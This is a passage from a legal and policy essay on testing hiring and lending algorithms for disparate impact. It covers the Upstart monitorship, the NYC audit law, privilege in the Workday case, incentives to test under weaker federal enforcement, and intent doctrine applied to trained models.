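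The benefit of trying more models falls quickly. If each model is an independent random draw, the 61st has only a 1 in 61 chance of being the best so far. In tests on credit and housing data, Hays and colleagues found that after about 60 models, each new one improved the result by only hundredths of a percent. In several cases, the gains were tiny before the tenth model.

This answers much of the objection about cost, but only for retraining by the same random procedure. The retailer could try a thousand new seeds and never learn what happens when it removes commuting distance from the model. *Selecting for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2025) uses mortgage lending to demonstrate a "horizontal" search, which compares different types of model as well as versions of one type. The stopping rule also depends on how much the firm says it values a smaller gap, so a firm that gives a low figure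 can stop almost immediately.

Gillis and colleagues avoid random search for linear models, which score people by a weighted sum of their inputs. Their method either finds the linear model with the smallest disparity or proves that no linear model improves on the current one. The proof applies only to the data used, and a different type of model might still do better.

They also set a stricter business test than overall accuracy. The alternative must not refuse a larger share of good borrowers or approve a larger share of bad ones. Suppose a lender earns $1,000 on each good $10,000 loan and loses $10,000 on each bad one. It should then lend only to people with at least a 91% chance of repaying. A model that approved two more good borrowers and one more bad one would make fewer mistakes overall but cost the lender $8,000. AUC can fail to reflect this kind of loss because it averages over every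 pass mark, while the firm uses only one.

### Is 0.778 equally effective?

The retailer's candidate model is slightly worse at ranking people than its current model. It would correctly rank two fewer pairs out of 1,000, where each pair has one person who stayed and one who left.

Under the older reading, that loss almost certainly doesn't matter. The Supreme Court's 1975 formula requires only that the alternative also serve the employer's legitimate interest, and the 1978 guidelines compare tests that are "substantially equally valid". The court in *Lorillard* said that avoiding some extra administrative cost does not justify a discriminatory practice. Even the stricter phrase "equally effective" need not mean identical. One federal judge read it as "equivalent, comparable, or commensurate", in a 1999 decision that a higher court reversed on other grounds.

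The Office of Legal Counsel took its stricter test, that an alternative must do "just as well", from *Callais*, where the Supreme Court applied the phrase to replacement electoral maps. If the test is read literally, the candidate fails because its AUC is 0.002 too low, and the retailer could also cite the cost of building and validating a new model. The model with a new random seed would pass because its AUC is the same, but it would leave nearly all of the gap.

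A judge could read "just as well" more generously and ignore differences too small to measure, but whether the 0.002 loss in AUC is too small depends on which standard error the judge uses. Suppose the retailer calculated both AUCs on 30,000 past employees, half of whom stayed. The standard error of each AUC is about 0.003, so 0.778 is well within the range the current model might score on another sample. But both models scored the same people and make many of the same mistakes, so the retailer can estimate the difference between their AUCs more precisely. If the two AUC estimates have a correlation of 0.95, the standard error of the difference is only about 0.0008, which makes the loss statistically significant.

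### The Upstart monitorship

This choice was central to a dispute over Upstart, a platform that uses machine learning to assess applicants for personal loans funded by banks and investors. In 2020 two advocacy groups, the NAACP Legal Defense Fund and the Student Borrower Protection Center, raised concerns about its use of applicants' education. The three organisations agreed to appoint a law firm, Relman Colfax, as an independent monitor with access to Upstart's data.

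Relman Colfax's *Fair Lending Monitorship of Upstart Network’s Lending Model* (2022) describes the search. The adverse impact ratio for Black applicants was below 0.90, the monitor's threshold for looking further. The monitor tried many combinations of inputs and settings, and judged them by Upstart's own error score, which covers both default and early repayment. Upstart calculates this score by splitting its data into parts, testing the model on each part after training it on the others, and averaging the results. The average had a standard error of 10 points, so the monitor proposed to accept any alternative whose error was no more than 10 points higher. It concentrated on two candidates:

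| Compared with Upstart's model | Model 2 | Model 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Error score | 4.8 points higher | 15.3 points higher |
| Loans that applicants accept | 3.7% more | 10.5% more |
| Expected profit for banks and investors | 3.6% lower | 12.2% lower |

Model 4 would have brought every group's ratio to at least 0.90, but its error was outside the range. The monitor would probably have recommended Model 2 if Upstart had not replaced its own model before the analysis was finished.

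The profit figures make it harder to say what counts as a business need. Upstart earns a fee on each loan, so either alternative would have raised its revenue, while its partners would have borne the losses. Upstart might have suffered indirectly if investors had taken their money elsewhere. The monitor cautioned that these estimates depend on the current model's predictions being exactly right, although that model appeared to overpredict defaults.

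The monitor also trained simplified models on loans made before December 2018. The fairer model's error was 8.9 points higher than the baseline's on other loans from the same years, but only 0.4 points higher on loans from early 2019, so the baseline lost nearly all of its accuracy advantage on newer loans. This evidence is weaker than it looks because the monitor used data up to early 2021 to decide which inputs to remove, so information from the test loans influenced the fairer model's design.

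Upstart accepted nearly all of the monitor's recommendations but rejected this standard for accuracy, and the two sides never agreed on it. According to Relman Colfax's final report, *Fair Lending Monitorship of Upstart Network’s Lending Model* (2024), Upstart measures the difference between two models directly, as in the retailer's second calculation. It argued that the monitor's wider range would reduce its accuracy unacceptably, because its investors are highly sensitive to errors. The monitor replied that developers optimise the current model for the same measure they use to judge the alternatives, so a fairer model will often score slightly worse. If a lender insists on exact equality, the monitor warned, it will rarely adopt a fairer model, and its testing risks becoming "window-dressing".

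Upstart had the better method for finding out which model is more accurate. The monitor was right that a statistically significant loss of accuracy can still be too small to matter, but its range doesn't measure what matters to the business either. According to the monitor, using 15 test results instead of 5 would have narrowed the range from 10 points to about 5, yet the extra results would not have changed profits.

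A more sensible approach would be to look at the losses the firm tolerates elsewhere. Relman Colfax reports that some lenders accept a 5% fall in an accuracy measure before they rebuild a model, and they could hardly argue that the same fall is unacceptable in a fairer model. Under a similar limit, the retailer's candidate, which loses about 0.3% of its AUC, would easily qualify. This approach might not have helped the monitor with Upstart, which updates its model for an average gain of just one point, because Model 2 would have lost 4.8 points.

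Upstart now uses adversarial debiasing, in which a second model checks the first for disparities and feeds back corrections. Upstart's *The Power of Adversarial Debiasing* presents the method as compatible with assessing credit risk accurately. Upstart says its approach can reduce disparities substantially, but the monitor did not verify this. At the time of the final report, Upstart cited operational costs and planned to use the method mainly when a group's ratio fell below 0.80, keeping a more traditional search for ratios between 0.80 and 0.90.

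Other lenders have no common method either. For *The Fair Lending Model*, Black, Bogen and colleagues (2026) interviewed 35 engineers, lawyers, regulators and vendors about fair lending programmes, which developed under pressure from bank examiners. Everyone they interviewed at a regulated lender described a team responsible for this work. Many lenders first rate each model by risk, then look most closely at those that decide who gets a loan and at what price. But their methods for testing for discrimination and searching for alternatives vary widely.

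### Trade-offs among several groups

A model that narrows the gap for one group can widen it for another. Suppose that removing commuting distance lowers the retailer's ratio for women from 0.95 to 0.78. The change would weaken the original claim against the retailer but could expose it to a new one on behalf of women. Relman Colfax would not recommend an alternative that created a significant new disparity for another group, or that predicted that group's risk much less accurately. These limits are reasonable, but each rules out more candidates. Gillis and colleagues let the tester minimise either the average gap between groups or the largest one. Minimising the largest gap is safer, because an average can hide a bad result for one group.

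Making outcomes more equal can also harm some members of the group it is meant to help. Caro, Gillis and Nelson (2024) warn that a lender can do this through noisy, inaccurate decisions about the most vulnerable borrowers. Some of these borrowers would get loans they can't repay, while others who could repay would still be refused. Caro, Gillis and Nelson propose that lenders and regulators weigh equal outcomes against equal accuracy instead of only minimising the gap in approvals.

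### Searching with language models

All of these searches used conventional predictive models. An employer that rents a language model usually can't retrain it from scratch, but it can compare different models, instructions and ways of asking for a decision. It should compare them using the full instructions it will give the model in practice, because Karvonen and Marks found that models that seemed unbiased with a bare prompt could favour one group once the prompt included realistic details about the employer.

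Developers have more options, such as editing a model's internal representations. Karvonen and Marks's edit removed most of the gap, and in one model it barely lowered the score on a test of general knowledge. But that score is weak evidence of how well a model picks employees. To judge whether the edited version works "just as well", the employer would need to know how well each version predicts job performance.

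## How would weaker enforcement change a company's reasons to test?

Searching for a fairer model costs money, and a company that never measures its disparities won't find any to fix. Its decision to test depends partly on how much an undiscovered disparity is likely to cost. The figures here are invented, but they show how weaker enforcement can reverse that decision.

Suppose an employer that does no testing has a 4% chance of a discrimination claim that costs it $5 million. Its expected cost is $200,000. For $120,000, it could test its screening tool and fix what it finds, which would cut the chance of a claim to 1%. Its expected cost from claims would then be $50,000, for a total of $170,000, so testing saves money. If regulators withdraw and both chances halve, testing no longer saves money, because the total is $145,000 with testing and $100,000 without it.

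Testing pays when the expected saving, which is the reduction in the chance of a claim multiplied by the claim's cost, exceeds the cost of testing and fixing problems. In this example the saving starts at $150,000, so testing stops paying if weaker enforcement cuts the chances of a claim by more than a fifth. Employers with more at stake are less sensitive to such a cut. If a claim would cost $20 million, testing would still pay after the chances halved, because it would cost $220,000 and save an expected $400,000. Weaker enforcement should therefore matter most to companies for which testing was only just worthwhile.

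This sum leaves out several things that can reverse the answer in either direction:

| Situation | No testing | Testing and fixing |
|---|---|---|
| Original chances | $200,000 | $170,000 |
| Both chances halved | $100,000 | $145,000 |
| Halved, but the fixed model also picks better staff, worth $60,000 | $100,000 | $85,000 |
| Halved, but a court holds the lack of testing against the employer, raising its chance from 2% to 3% | $150,000 | $145,000 |
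| Original chances, but the fix adds a 1% chance of a $5 million claim from another group | $200,000 | $220,000 |

The last row matters more now than it did before 2025, because federal agencies have turned their attention to intentional discrimination, including against white and male workers. Venable's *CFPB Makes Significant Changes to Regulation B* warns lenders about the same risk. A lender that replaces an input to help one group may make results worse for another, and its own analysis could then support a "reverse discrimination" claim.

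Customers and public opinion can also give a company reasons to test, whatever the federal government does. For example, a bank can refuse to buy a model without test results, and pressure from advocacy groups led Upstart to accept its monitor.

The calculation also assumes that an employer fixes whatever it finds. Suppose the $120,000 consists of $20,000 for the test and $100,000 for the fix. If the employer tests but leaves the gap in place, and this raises its chance of a costly claim from 4% to 6%, its total is $320,000, the highest of any option. An employer that doubts it would pay for a fix has a good reason not to test. Wright and colleagues (2024) call this kind of response to legal risk "deliberate ignorance" in *Null Compliance*.

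### Can plaintiffs get the test results?

Once a suit survives a motion to dismiss, plaintiffs can usually demand the company's internal documents. A spreadsheet showing selection rates of 40% for one group and 20% for another would give them the first step of a disparate impact claim. It would not prove intentional discrimination, since Judge Lin held in the Workday case that knowing about an effect is different from intending it.

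Test results can do more damage at the third step, because an employer that found an equally good model with a smaller gap but kept the old one may have refused a less discriminatory alternative. The Office of Legal Counsel's narrow reading of Title VII makes this record more dangerous in one way, because the Office treats refusing such an alternative as a sign of intent. An employer that never searched has refused nothing, so under the narrow reading it would be better off not knowing.

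Companies can reduce this risk by testing under attorney-client privilege, which protects confidential communications made to obtain legal advice. The Workday plaintiffs asked for the company's bias tests of its Candidate Skills Match feature, but Magistrate Judge Laurel Beeler denied the request on 29 May 2026. Maatman, Brown and Underwood write in *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing* that Workday's lawyers had curated the data and used the results in their legal work. The law firm Houston Harbaugh reports that the ruling covers the data, the testing code and the results, which Workday had shared only with people who needed them for legal advice.

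The ruling makes testing less risky, so it should encourage more of it. But if privilege limits the results to lawyers and a few analysts, the engineers who could fix the model may not learn what is wrong with it. A company also generally cannot rely on its good results in court while withholding the bad ones, so it has to decide, often before it knows the result, whether a test is for private advice or for its public defence.

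Privilege does not cover the underlying facts, so plaintiffs who get the applicants' records can run their own analysis. But in this case Beeler also ruled that Workday did not have to produce its customers' applicant data. Under the contract, each customer owns its content, so according to CDF Labor Law (2026), Workday lacked the control over it that the discovery rules require. The plaintiffs would have to seek the records from the employers, who number in the hundreds.

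Congress created a separate privilege in 1996 for lenders that test themselves and correct likely violations. It covers only tests that generate new information, such as sending pairs of mystery shoppers to a branch. A name-swap test of a credit model might qualify, because it uses invented applicants. Comparing approval rates from existing loan files does not qualify, although that analysis is the most relevant to disparate impact.

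### Claims can outlast an administration

Lawsuits under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act must generally be filed within five years. A borrower refused credit in June 2026 can sue until June 2031, more than two years after the next president takes office. Winthrop & Weinstine's *CFPB Finalizes Rule to Eliminate Disparate Impact from Regulation B* cautions banks that a future administration could review their current conduct. But Venable thinks regulators are unlikely to pursue unintentional conduct from a period when Regulation B excluded disparate impact.

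Venable is probably right about loans refused since the new rule took effect, because lenders can rely on the Act's good-faith defence. It doesn't protect them for loans they refused earlier, when the regulation still included the effects test.

Deadlines for hiring claims are much shorter. A rejected applicant has 180 days to file a charge with the EEOC, or 300 in most states. But the Supreme Court held in 2010 that an employer can commit a new violation each time it uses a discriminatory test result. An employer still using its 2026 screener in 2029 could face a more active EEOC over the applicants it rejects that year. So a company that expects to keep a model for years has more reason to test it than one that will replace it next spring.

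### New York City's audit law

New York City requires employers to test some hiring tools, but for years it barely enforced the requirement. Since July 2023, Local Law 144 has allowed employers to use certain automated tools in hiring and promotion only if an independent auditor has checked them within the past year. Employers must tell applicants about the tool and publish a summary that gives, by race and sex, selection rates (or rates of above-median scores) and adverse impact ratios. The law sets no minimum ratio, so an employer could publish a ratio of 0.5 and still comply, and a plaintiff could use that ratio as evidence for a federal claim.

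In late 2023, Wright and colleagues had 155 students search the websites of 391 employers as a job seeker might. The students found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to applicants. Among the 267 employers with open jobs in the city, 14 had posted an audit.

The other employers may not have broken the law, because some may not use such tools and others may use them in ways it does not cover. The law covers a tool's score only if the employer relies on it alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. Two employers can therefore use identical software and have different duties. Of 26 employers that answered a follow-up survey, 23 said the law did not apply to them, and one said it had stopped using such tools for New York jobs while keeping them elsewhere. Wright and colleagues use the term "null compliance" for cases where an outsider who finds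 no audit cannot tell whether the law required one.

Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (*Auditing the Audits*, 2025) found 116 audits in 44 reports by November 2024, covering about 2% of the Fortune 500. They could find a 2024 successor for only 13 of the 25 reports from 2023. Some auditors had tested tools on randomly generated scores, which can't show how a tool treats anyone. In 83% of the audits, race or sex was missing for some applicants.

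Employers may have withheld bad audit results. Only nine of the 386 ratios that Wright and colleagues collected were below 0.8, yet auditors interviewed for a companion study said that many tools on the market, perhaps most, fall below 0.8. Several auditors described clients who paid for an audit and then declined to publish it. One employer took down a report with ratios below 0.8 in two categories, though nobody outside the company knows why. Wright and colleagues say their data are consistent with selective publication but cannot prove it.

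Nine of 386 ratios (2.3%) fell below 0.8, while Gerchick and colleagues report that 53% of audits had at least one ratio below 0.8. The figures differ mostly because the second counts audits rather than individual ratios. The earlier reports contained about 30 ratios each. If 2.3% of ratios fall below 0.8 at random, about half of all reports with 30 ratios would contain at least one.

The fines explain why an employer might not publish a bad audit. The maximum fine is $1,500 a day, or $547,500 a year for a single continuing violation. Suppose that publishing a bad ratio would add two percentage points to the chance of a $5 million claim, an expected cost of $100,000. The employer would then save money on average by hiding the audit if its chance of paying a full year's fines were below about 18%.

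The real chance was probably far lower. The State Comptroller reviewed the city's enforcement up to June 2025 and called it "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The city's consumer and worker protection department had checked 32 companies and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff checked the same companies and found at least 17 potential ones. When they phoned the city's hotline with test complaints, 75% of the calls never reached the department. *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, by Timko and Schmidt, reports that one caller was told to complain to the employer.

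The department replied that it saw no evidence of widespread violations and lacked the resources to do more than respond to complaints. It fully accepted 10 of the 13 recommendations but declined to study why so few people complain or to create a process for finding violators without a complaint. Those refusals matter because applicants rarely know that a tool rejected them.

Enforcement may be getting tougher. Sam Levine, who ran consumer protection at the FTC under President Biden, took over the department in early 2026. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026) describes a larger budget, more staff, a new data analysis division and an early focus on algorithmic decisions. If he starts fining employers and many more audits appear, that would suggest that fear of publication, and not just the law's narrow scope, kept the number of audits low before.

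### State rules that make testing count

California gives employers a reason to test without requiring it. Its employment rules, in force since 1 October 2025, make anti-bias testing relevant to both claims and defences. Manatt's *California Regulates AI In The Workplace* quotes the provision, which covers "evidence, or the lack of evidence" of testing. A court can also consider how good, recent and broad the testing was, what it found, and what the employer did about it.

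An employer that tests carefully and fixes a problem can offer that record in its defence. Greenberg Traurig's *Beyond Bias* points out that having no record may count against the employer. The fourth row of the table shows this case, in which testing is still worthwhile after weaker federal enforcement halves the risk. The provision helps an employer much less if it finds a problem and does nothing, because its response is part of the evidence.

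The rule can also conflict with privilege, because an employer that keeps its tests confidential, as Workday did, may have trouble claiming credit for them. One solution is to run an early test under privilege, fix the model, and then commission a second test for disclosure. A plaintiff's lawyer would ask what happened before the second test, but applicants would still be better off than if nobody had tested the model.

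Employers in California must also keep employment records, including automated-decision data, for at least four years, according to the California Civil Rights Department's *Civil Rights Council Secures Approval for Regulations to Protect Against Employment Discrimination* (2025). An employer therefore gains less by not testing, because a plaintiff's expert may be able to run the test later on the employer's own data.

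Connecticut will take a similar approach from October 2027. Its law does not require bias audits, but courts and the state's human rights commission may consider evidence of testing when they judge a discrimination claim (Cunningham and Witt, 2026, *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions*). Neither state guarantees that testing will protect a company from liability, and it is too early to know how much weight judges will give it.

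### What federal examiners found in credit models

The CFPB's *Supervisory Highlights* (January 2025) provides the best evidence that outside pressure leads companies to search. Examiners reviewed credit card lenders and found worse results for Black and Hispanic applicants in approvals and prices. The lenders' scoring models contributed to some of these gaps.

The examiners then looked for alternative models themselves, using free, open-source tools and keeping each lender's credit strategy, type of algorithm and settings. For most of the models they reviewed, they found alternatives that appeared to reduce the disparities meaningfully while predicting about as well. The lenders had not searched adequately, even though the Bureau's regulation still recognised disparate impact at the time.

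Some car lenders used more than a thousand inputs. They kept any input that seemed to improve accuracy, without measuring by how much or recording why the business needed it. Some of these inputs were among the best predictors of an applicant's race or another protected trait.

The Bureau told the lenders to test for disparities, document the business need, set a benchmark for meeting it, and search for alternatives whenever they found a gap. The card lenders began building a search process, and the car lenders submitted new policies.

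The threat of liability alone had not led these companies to search well, but an examiner's instruction at least got them to start. This suggests that ending examinations may reduce testing more than the small number of past lawsuits would imply. The evidence is limited because the Bureau named no lenders, gave no figures for the size of the gaps or the loss of accuracy, and did not choose lenders at random. It also had an interest in showing that its examinations worked.

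### Have companies tested less since 2025?

No published study appears to show whether the federal withdrawal has caused companies to test less, and the available evidence is mostly prediction. Venable, a law firm that advises lenders, expects mortgage lenders to continue thorough testing because the Fair Housing Act still covers them. It says some other lenders may cut back, particularly to avoid creating analyses that could be used in litigation, but it advises against abandoning testing altogether. Venable does not report what any lender has done.

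Other signs are just as indirect. The lenders that Black, Bogen and colleagues interviewed for their 2026 study had fair lending teams, but interviews at one point in time cannot show a trend. The FTC has relaxed some obligations in past settlements with car dealers, but a dealer released from an obligation may still choose to meet it. BLDS and SolasAI, the testing firms suing over the credit rule, may have to produce evidence of lost customers, though they have a commercial interest in what that evidence shows.

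Outsiders would struggle to see a cutback because few companies publish their tests. A bank could close its fairness team but have the same analysts do the same work under the name of model validation. Another could keep its team but stop asking it to search for less discriminatory alternatives.

Lending is a good area in which to study this question. The July 2026 rule weakened the federal claim for car loans but left the Fair Housing Act claim for mortgages intact. A researcher with access to lenders' records could compare how often the same banks tested their car loan and mortgage models before and after the rule. If testing fell for car loans and held steady for mortgages, the rule would be the likely cause. State law would complicate the comparison, since some states' laws still cover car loans.

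### Could less liability lead to better models and more honest tests?

Supporters of the withdrawal predict the opposite. If liability pushes companies to balance their results by race, some of what they now call fairness testing is part of that balancing, and losing it would do little harm.

Less liability could also help borrowers. Venable expects lenders outside housing to experiment more with new inputs, alternative data and machine learning. Suppose a lender could use rent payment records to approve people with no credit history. Under the effects test, it might have kept turning those people down rather than use the records, for fear that one group would benefit less than another, even if every group got more loans.

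The argument that weaker enforcement would encourage candour is even stronger. If a disparity is no longer evidence of a violation, engineers can discuss it in an email without consulting a lawyer first. The New York audits partly support this, since Wright and colleagues suggest that fear of lawsuits is one reason employers withhold bad results.

But the federal government has removed only part of the liability. Title VII suits, mortgage claims and state laws all remain, so recording a bad test result is still legally risky, while fewer federal officials will ask to see one. This combination may discourage candour more than either full enforcement or full repeal would. Protecting companies that test, disclose and fix problems would encourage honest testing more directly. Wright and colleagues found that federal law offered no such protection for the New York audits.

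Business interest alone is also unlikely to make companies check their tools. Burrows (2026), in *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age*, calls disparate impact law one of the few legal incentives to make sure that hiring systems work as advertised. She describes a trucking company that rejected women drivers because of a test, without evidence that the test was related to the job. Many of the women had already done the work successfully, and the company paid to settle an EEOC suit in 2021. One case does not show how common rejecting capable workers is, but employers rarely learn about the good workers they reject, so they can lose money this way for years without noticing.

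### What federal buyers ask for

The government also influences testing by buying AI systems. In 2024, White House budget office guidance told agencies to check AI systems that affect people's rights for significant disparities between demographic groups. The guidance that replaced it in April 2025 still requires testing and an impact assessment for high-impact uses, but drops the separate duty to look for those disparities.

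In July 2025 Trump added a different requirement with Executive Order 14319, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, which allows agencies to buy only language models that follow two "unbiased AI principles". A model must be truthful when people ask for facts or analysis, and it must be ideologically neutral, so its developer may not deliberately build in partisan judgments that the user did not ask for. In December 2025 the budget office told agencies how to write these principles into contracts. A vendor that breaks them can lose the contract and have to pay for removing its model.

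"Bias" here means something different from what it means in disparate impact law. A developer could show that its model answers questions about both parties' policies equally well without knowing whether it selects Black and white applicants at equal rates. Both kinds of test draw on the same staff and computing budget, and a large federal contract gives the developer more reason to run the first. Anthropic's published bias results already cover political even-handedness and stereotypes but not selection rates, though there is no evidence that the order caused this.

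The purchasing rules give vendors more reason to test for unequal treatment than for unequal results. The order lists discrimination by race or sex among its objections, so a vendor would still have reason to run name-swap tests and correct a preference for Black names like the one Gao and colleagues found. The vendor has less reason to measure a gap in outcomes that comes from postcodes or degrees. If it narrowed such a gap by changing what the model says, it might even worry that a federal buyer would call the change ideological.

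### Will the developer or the deployer test?

Developers and employers can each reasonably claim that the other is in a better position to test. A developer can change the model but often lacks its customers' applicant data or the right to use it. An employer can count which applicants get through but usually cannot retrain the model.

The cost of testing makes the problem worse. Suppose 100 employers use the same screener, and testing and fixing it would cost $120,000 and cut each employer's expected liability by $3,000. No employer would pay for that alone, but their combined expected liability would fall by $300,000, so the work is worth doing once, by the developer. The developer has no reason to do it, however, unless customers pay more for a tested product or the developer itself can be sued.

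New York City put the whole duty to audit on employers, because it can regulate employers within its borders but not a software company elsewhere. The auditors that employers hired often had no direct access to the model or its training data. The rules also let employers pool their data, so an employer could publish an audit that included few or none of its own applicants. Gerchick and colleagues found reports from different employers with identical results.

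Legal pressure on developers is growing in California. Judge Lin's rulings against Workday make a vendor's own liability more plausible, and CalChamber's *California Modifies Employment Discrimination Regulations to Include Automated-Decision Systems* notes that developers may be directly liable under the state's employment law. Direct liability would give the developer in the example a share of the $300,000 gain. It may also make developers more likely to test through their lawyers, which would keep the results from customers.

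Employers can deal with some of this in their contracts. Cunningham and Witt advise them to require transparency, help with audits and notice of changes to the model. A large employer can probably get these terms, but a small one may have to accept the vendor's standard contract. A language model's bias can depend on the employer's prompt, so even if the developer tested the model fully, each employer would still have to test the version it runs.

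## Can learned behaviour be judged by intent?

To win an intent-based claim, a plaintiff has to show why someone made a decision. That is harder with a trained model, because developers choose the data and the goal, but an automatic procedure determines how much each input counts. For example, the screener from the first section marks people down for certain postcodes, although nobody wrote a rule about postcodes.

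### How training creates a disparity

Barocas and Selbst (2016) argue in *Big Data's Disparate Impact* that this kind of discrimination is an "emergent property" of using an algorithm and rarely a conscious choice by its programmers. *Written Testimony of Solon Barocas* (2015) explains to the EEOC how it arises.

A developer begins by turning a vague aim, such as finding good employees, into something a computer can count. A shop could define a good employee as one who stays for six months or one who sells the most per hour. Both definitions are reasonable, but they may favour different groups, and the developer may never compare them.

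A model learns from past examples, which can carry old prejudice. If managers used to reject graduates of women's colleges or historically Black colleges, a model trained on their decisions can learn to do the same. A model trained on performance reviews can likewise learn to underrate disabled people if supervisors did, because training treats the reviews as accurate.

Uneven data cause a different problem. Suppose an employer's records cover 950 younger workers and 50 older ones, and the best older workers tend to have different qualifications from the best younger ones. A rule that classifies 90% of the younger workers correctly but only 60% of the older ones is 88.5% accurate overall. Because that score looks good, the developer may not notice how badly the rule works for older workers. More detailed information about each applicant might help, but employers often prefer information that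 is easier to get, such as the reputation of a university.

Even a model trained on accurate data can produce unequal outcomes if its best predictors are proxies for a protected trait. Evolv, a hiring software company, found that commuting distance was one of the best predictors of who would quit. It left this input out because racial segregation in housing links distance to race, but other companies kept it. Barocas and Selbst concede that there is no obvious way to decide how closely an input must correlate with a protected trait to be a concern.

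Xiang (2022) cites a large body of research showing that removing race and its closest proxies from a model's inputs does little to prevent bias. A model with hundreds of inputs can combine many weak predictors of race into a strong one. Xiang also describes a proposed HUD rule that would have shielded housing algorithms from disparate impact claims if they didn't use race or close proxies for it. HUD dropped that language from the final rule.

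### The health algorithm that predicted cost

The hospital in the first section, whose AI system passes over equally sick Black patients, resembles a real case. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (2019), Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues studied software that a large academic hospital used to choose patients for a programme of extra nursing and appointments. They had records for 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients. The hospital automatically identified patients for the programme if their risk scores were in the top 3%, and asked doctors to consider others in the top 45%.

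At the cut-off for the top 3% of scores, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions and white patients 3.8. A Black patient therefore had to be sicker to get the same score, although the software did not use race as an input.

The disparity arose because the developer had trained the software to predict each patient's medical costs in the following year. It did this about equally well for both groups, but caring for Black patients cost $1,801 less a year than caring for white patients with the same number of chronic illnesses. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest several reasons, including difficulty getting to appointments, distrust of the health system and doctors' own bias. Whatever the reasons, a model that predicts cost accurately will underestimate how ill Black patients are.

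The researchers then trained three models of their own, changing only the target and leaving race out of all of them:

| Target | Black share of the top 3% | Share of all costs in the top 3% | Share of all active chronic conditions in the top 3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 14.1% | 16.5% | 10.5% |
| Avoidable cost (emergencies and hospital stays) | 21.0% | 14.2% | 13.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 26.7% | 12.1% | 14.8% |

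Predicting cost instead of illness nearly halved the share of Black patients in the group that gets extra care. A more famous figure from the study, a rise in that share from 17.7% to 46.5%, comes from a simulation that replaced healthier white patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it until the two groups were equally ill at the margin. The simulation measures the unfairness of the original scores, but the table better shows what a hospital could achieve by changing what the algorithm predicts.

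Doctors corrected little of this. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2% were Black, compared with the 18.3% expected if the hospital had picked at random among patients with similar scores.

Predicting cost was a deliberate choice, but it was made for ordinary reasons. Insurance claims record cost well, the programme was partly meant to save money, and much of the industry did the same. The researchers contacted the manufacturer, which confirmed the result in its own data on 3.7 million patients. Together they tried predicting a combination of health and cost, which reduced the excess illness among Black patients, compared with white patients at the same score, by 84%. Since *Sandoval*, patients suing under Title VI have had to prove intentional discrimination, and nothing in this history suggests that anybody wanted Black patients to get less care.

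### "Because of" and "in spite of"

The modern constitutional rule comes from *Washington v. Davis* (1976), a case about police recruits in Washington, D.C. Black applicants failed a test of verbal skill about four times as often as white applicants, and an appeals court ruled for them using the standard from *Griggs*. The Supreme Court reversed, holding that an unequal effect alone does not violate the Constitution. Judges may still infer a discriminatory purpose from all the facts, including the effect, and sometimes an exclusion is so complete that only race can plausibly explain it.

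Three years later the Court considered whether knowing about an effect amounts to intending it. Massachusetts ranked veterans who passed a civil service exam above all other passing candidates. Helen Feeney, a non-veteran, got the second-highest score for one job but ranked sixth, behind five male veterans. She argued that people intend the foreseeable results of their actions, and that the state knew most veterans were men.

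In *Personnel Administrator of Massachusetts v. Feeney* (1979), the Court agreed that the state had foreseen the harm to women but ruled against Feeney. A discriminatory purpose means that the decision-maker "selected or reaffirmed" a policy at least partly "because of" its effect on a group, not merely "in spite of" it. When an effect is as predictable as it was in this case, a court may draw a strong inference that the state wanted it. But the Court called an inference "a working tool, not a synonym for proof", and the law's history suggested that the state wanted to help veterans.

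Under this test, a firm that adds postcodes to its screener for accuracy, knowing that fewer Black applicants will pass, acts in spite of the effect. A firm that adds them to keep Black applicants out acts because of the effect, even though its screener could be identical to the first firm's.

Few people write down a racist motive, so plaintiffs rely on circumstantial evidence. The Supreme Court listed the main kinds in *Arlington Heights* (1977), after a Chicago suburb refused to rezone land for a housing project that would probably have been racially mixed. Most of them have equivalents in the development of a model:

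| Evidence | In a zoning case | With an AI screener |
|---|---|---|
| Effect | A pattern that only race explains | An input excludes nearly all Black applicants and few others |
| History | Earlier official acts with a discriminatory aim | The firm openly preferred white applicants before it bought the tool |
| Sequence of events | The town rezones when it hears of integrated housing | The firm adds postcodes soon after more Black applicants start to pass |
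| Unusual procedure | Officials skip a normal step | Engineers skip the usual accuracy check for one input |
| Unusual substance | The usual factors favour the opposite decision | The firm keeps an input that makes predictions worse |
| Records | Minutes, reports and statements | Emails, design notes and prompts |

The housing developer lost because the suburb had reserved the area for single-family homes since 1959 and had followed its normal procedure. The developer had to show that race was a motivating factor, though it need not have been the only one. Even then, the suburb could have won by proving that it would have made the same decision anyway. Under Title VII, an employer who proves this has, since 1991, been able to limit the remedies but is still liable.

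These cases interpret the Constitution, but courts use similar reasoning for private employers. The FTC cites *Feeney* and *Arlington Heights* to argue that intent law is good enough, since judges have decades of experience at spotting neutral excuses for discrimination. Bains replies that developers don't design most AI systems to discriminate. Both points are sound, but they concern different cases. The methods in the table can uncover a motive that someone has hidden in a model. Barocas and Selbst think such cases will be rare, since a prejudiced employer already has easier ways to avoid detection. There was probably no such motive behind the health algorithm, so better ways of detecting intent would not have helped the patients.

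### Whose intent could count?

The developer's intent is the obvious one to examine, because the developer chooses the target, the data and the inputs, although the people who build a tool often know little about who will apply through it. Judge Lin dismissed Mobley's intentional discrimination claims against Workday for lack of specific facts. Cooley's *California Federal Court Clears Path for Software Developers’ Potential Employment Discrimination Liability* (2024) notes that Mobley may ask to restore them if Workday's documents reveal an intent to discriminate.

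The employer using the tool has its own intentions when it sets a pass mark or writes a prompt. The EEOC sued iTutorGroup, an online tutoring company, for programming its software to reject women aged 55 or over and men aged 60 or over. One rejected applicant got an interview after sending the same application with a later birth date. The company settled for $365,000 in 2023. Intent was easy to identify in that case because someone had written the rule. An employer that asks a language model to prefer "digital natives" leaves similar evidence in its prompt, but one that asks only for the best candidates does not.

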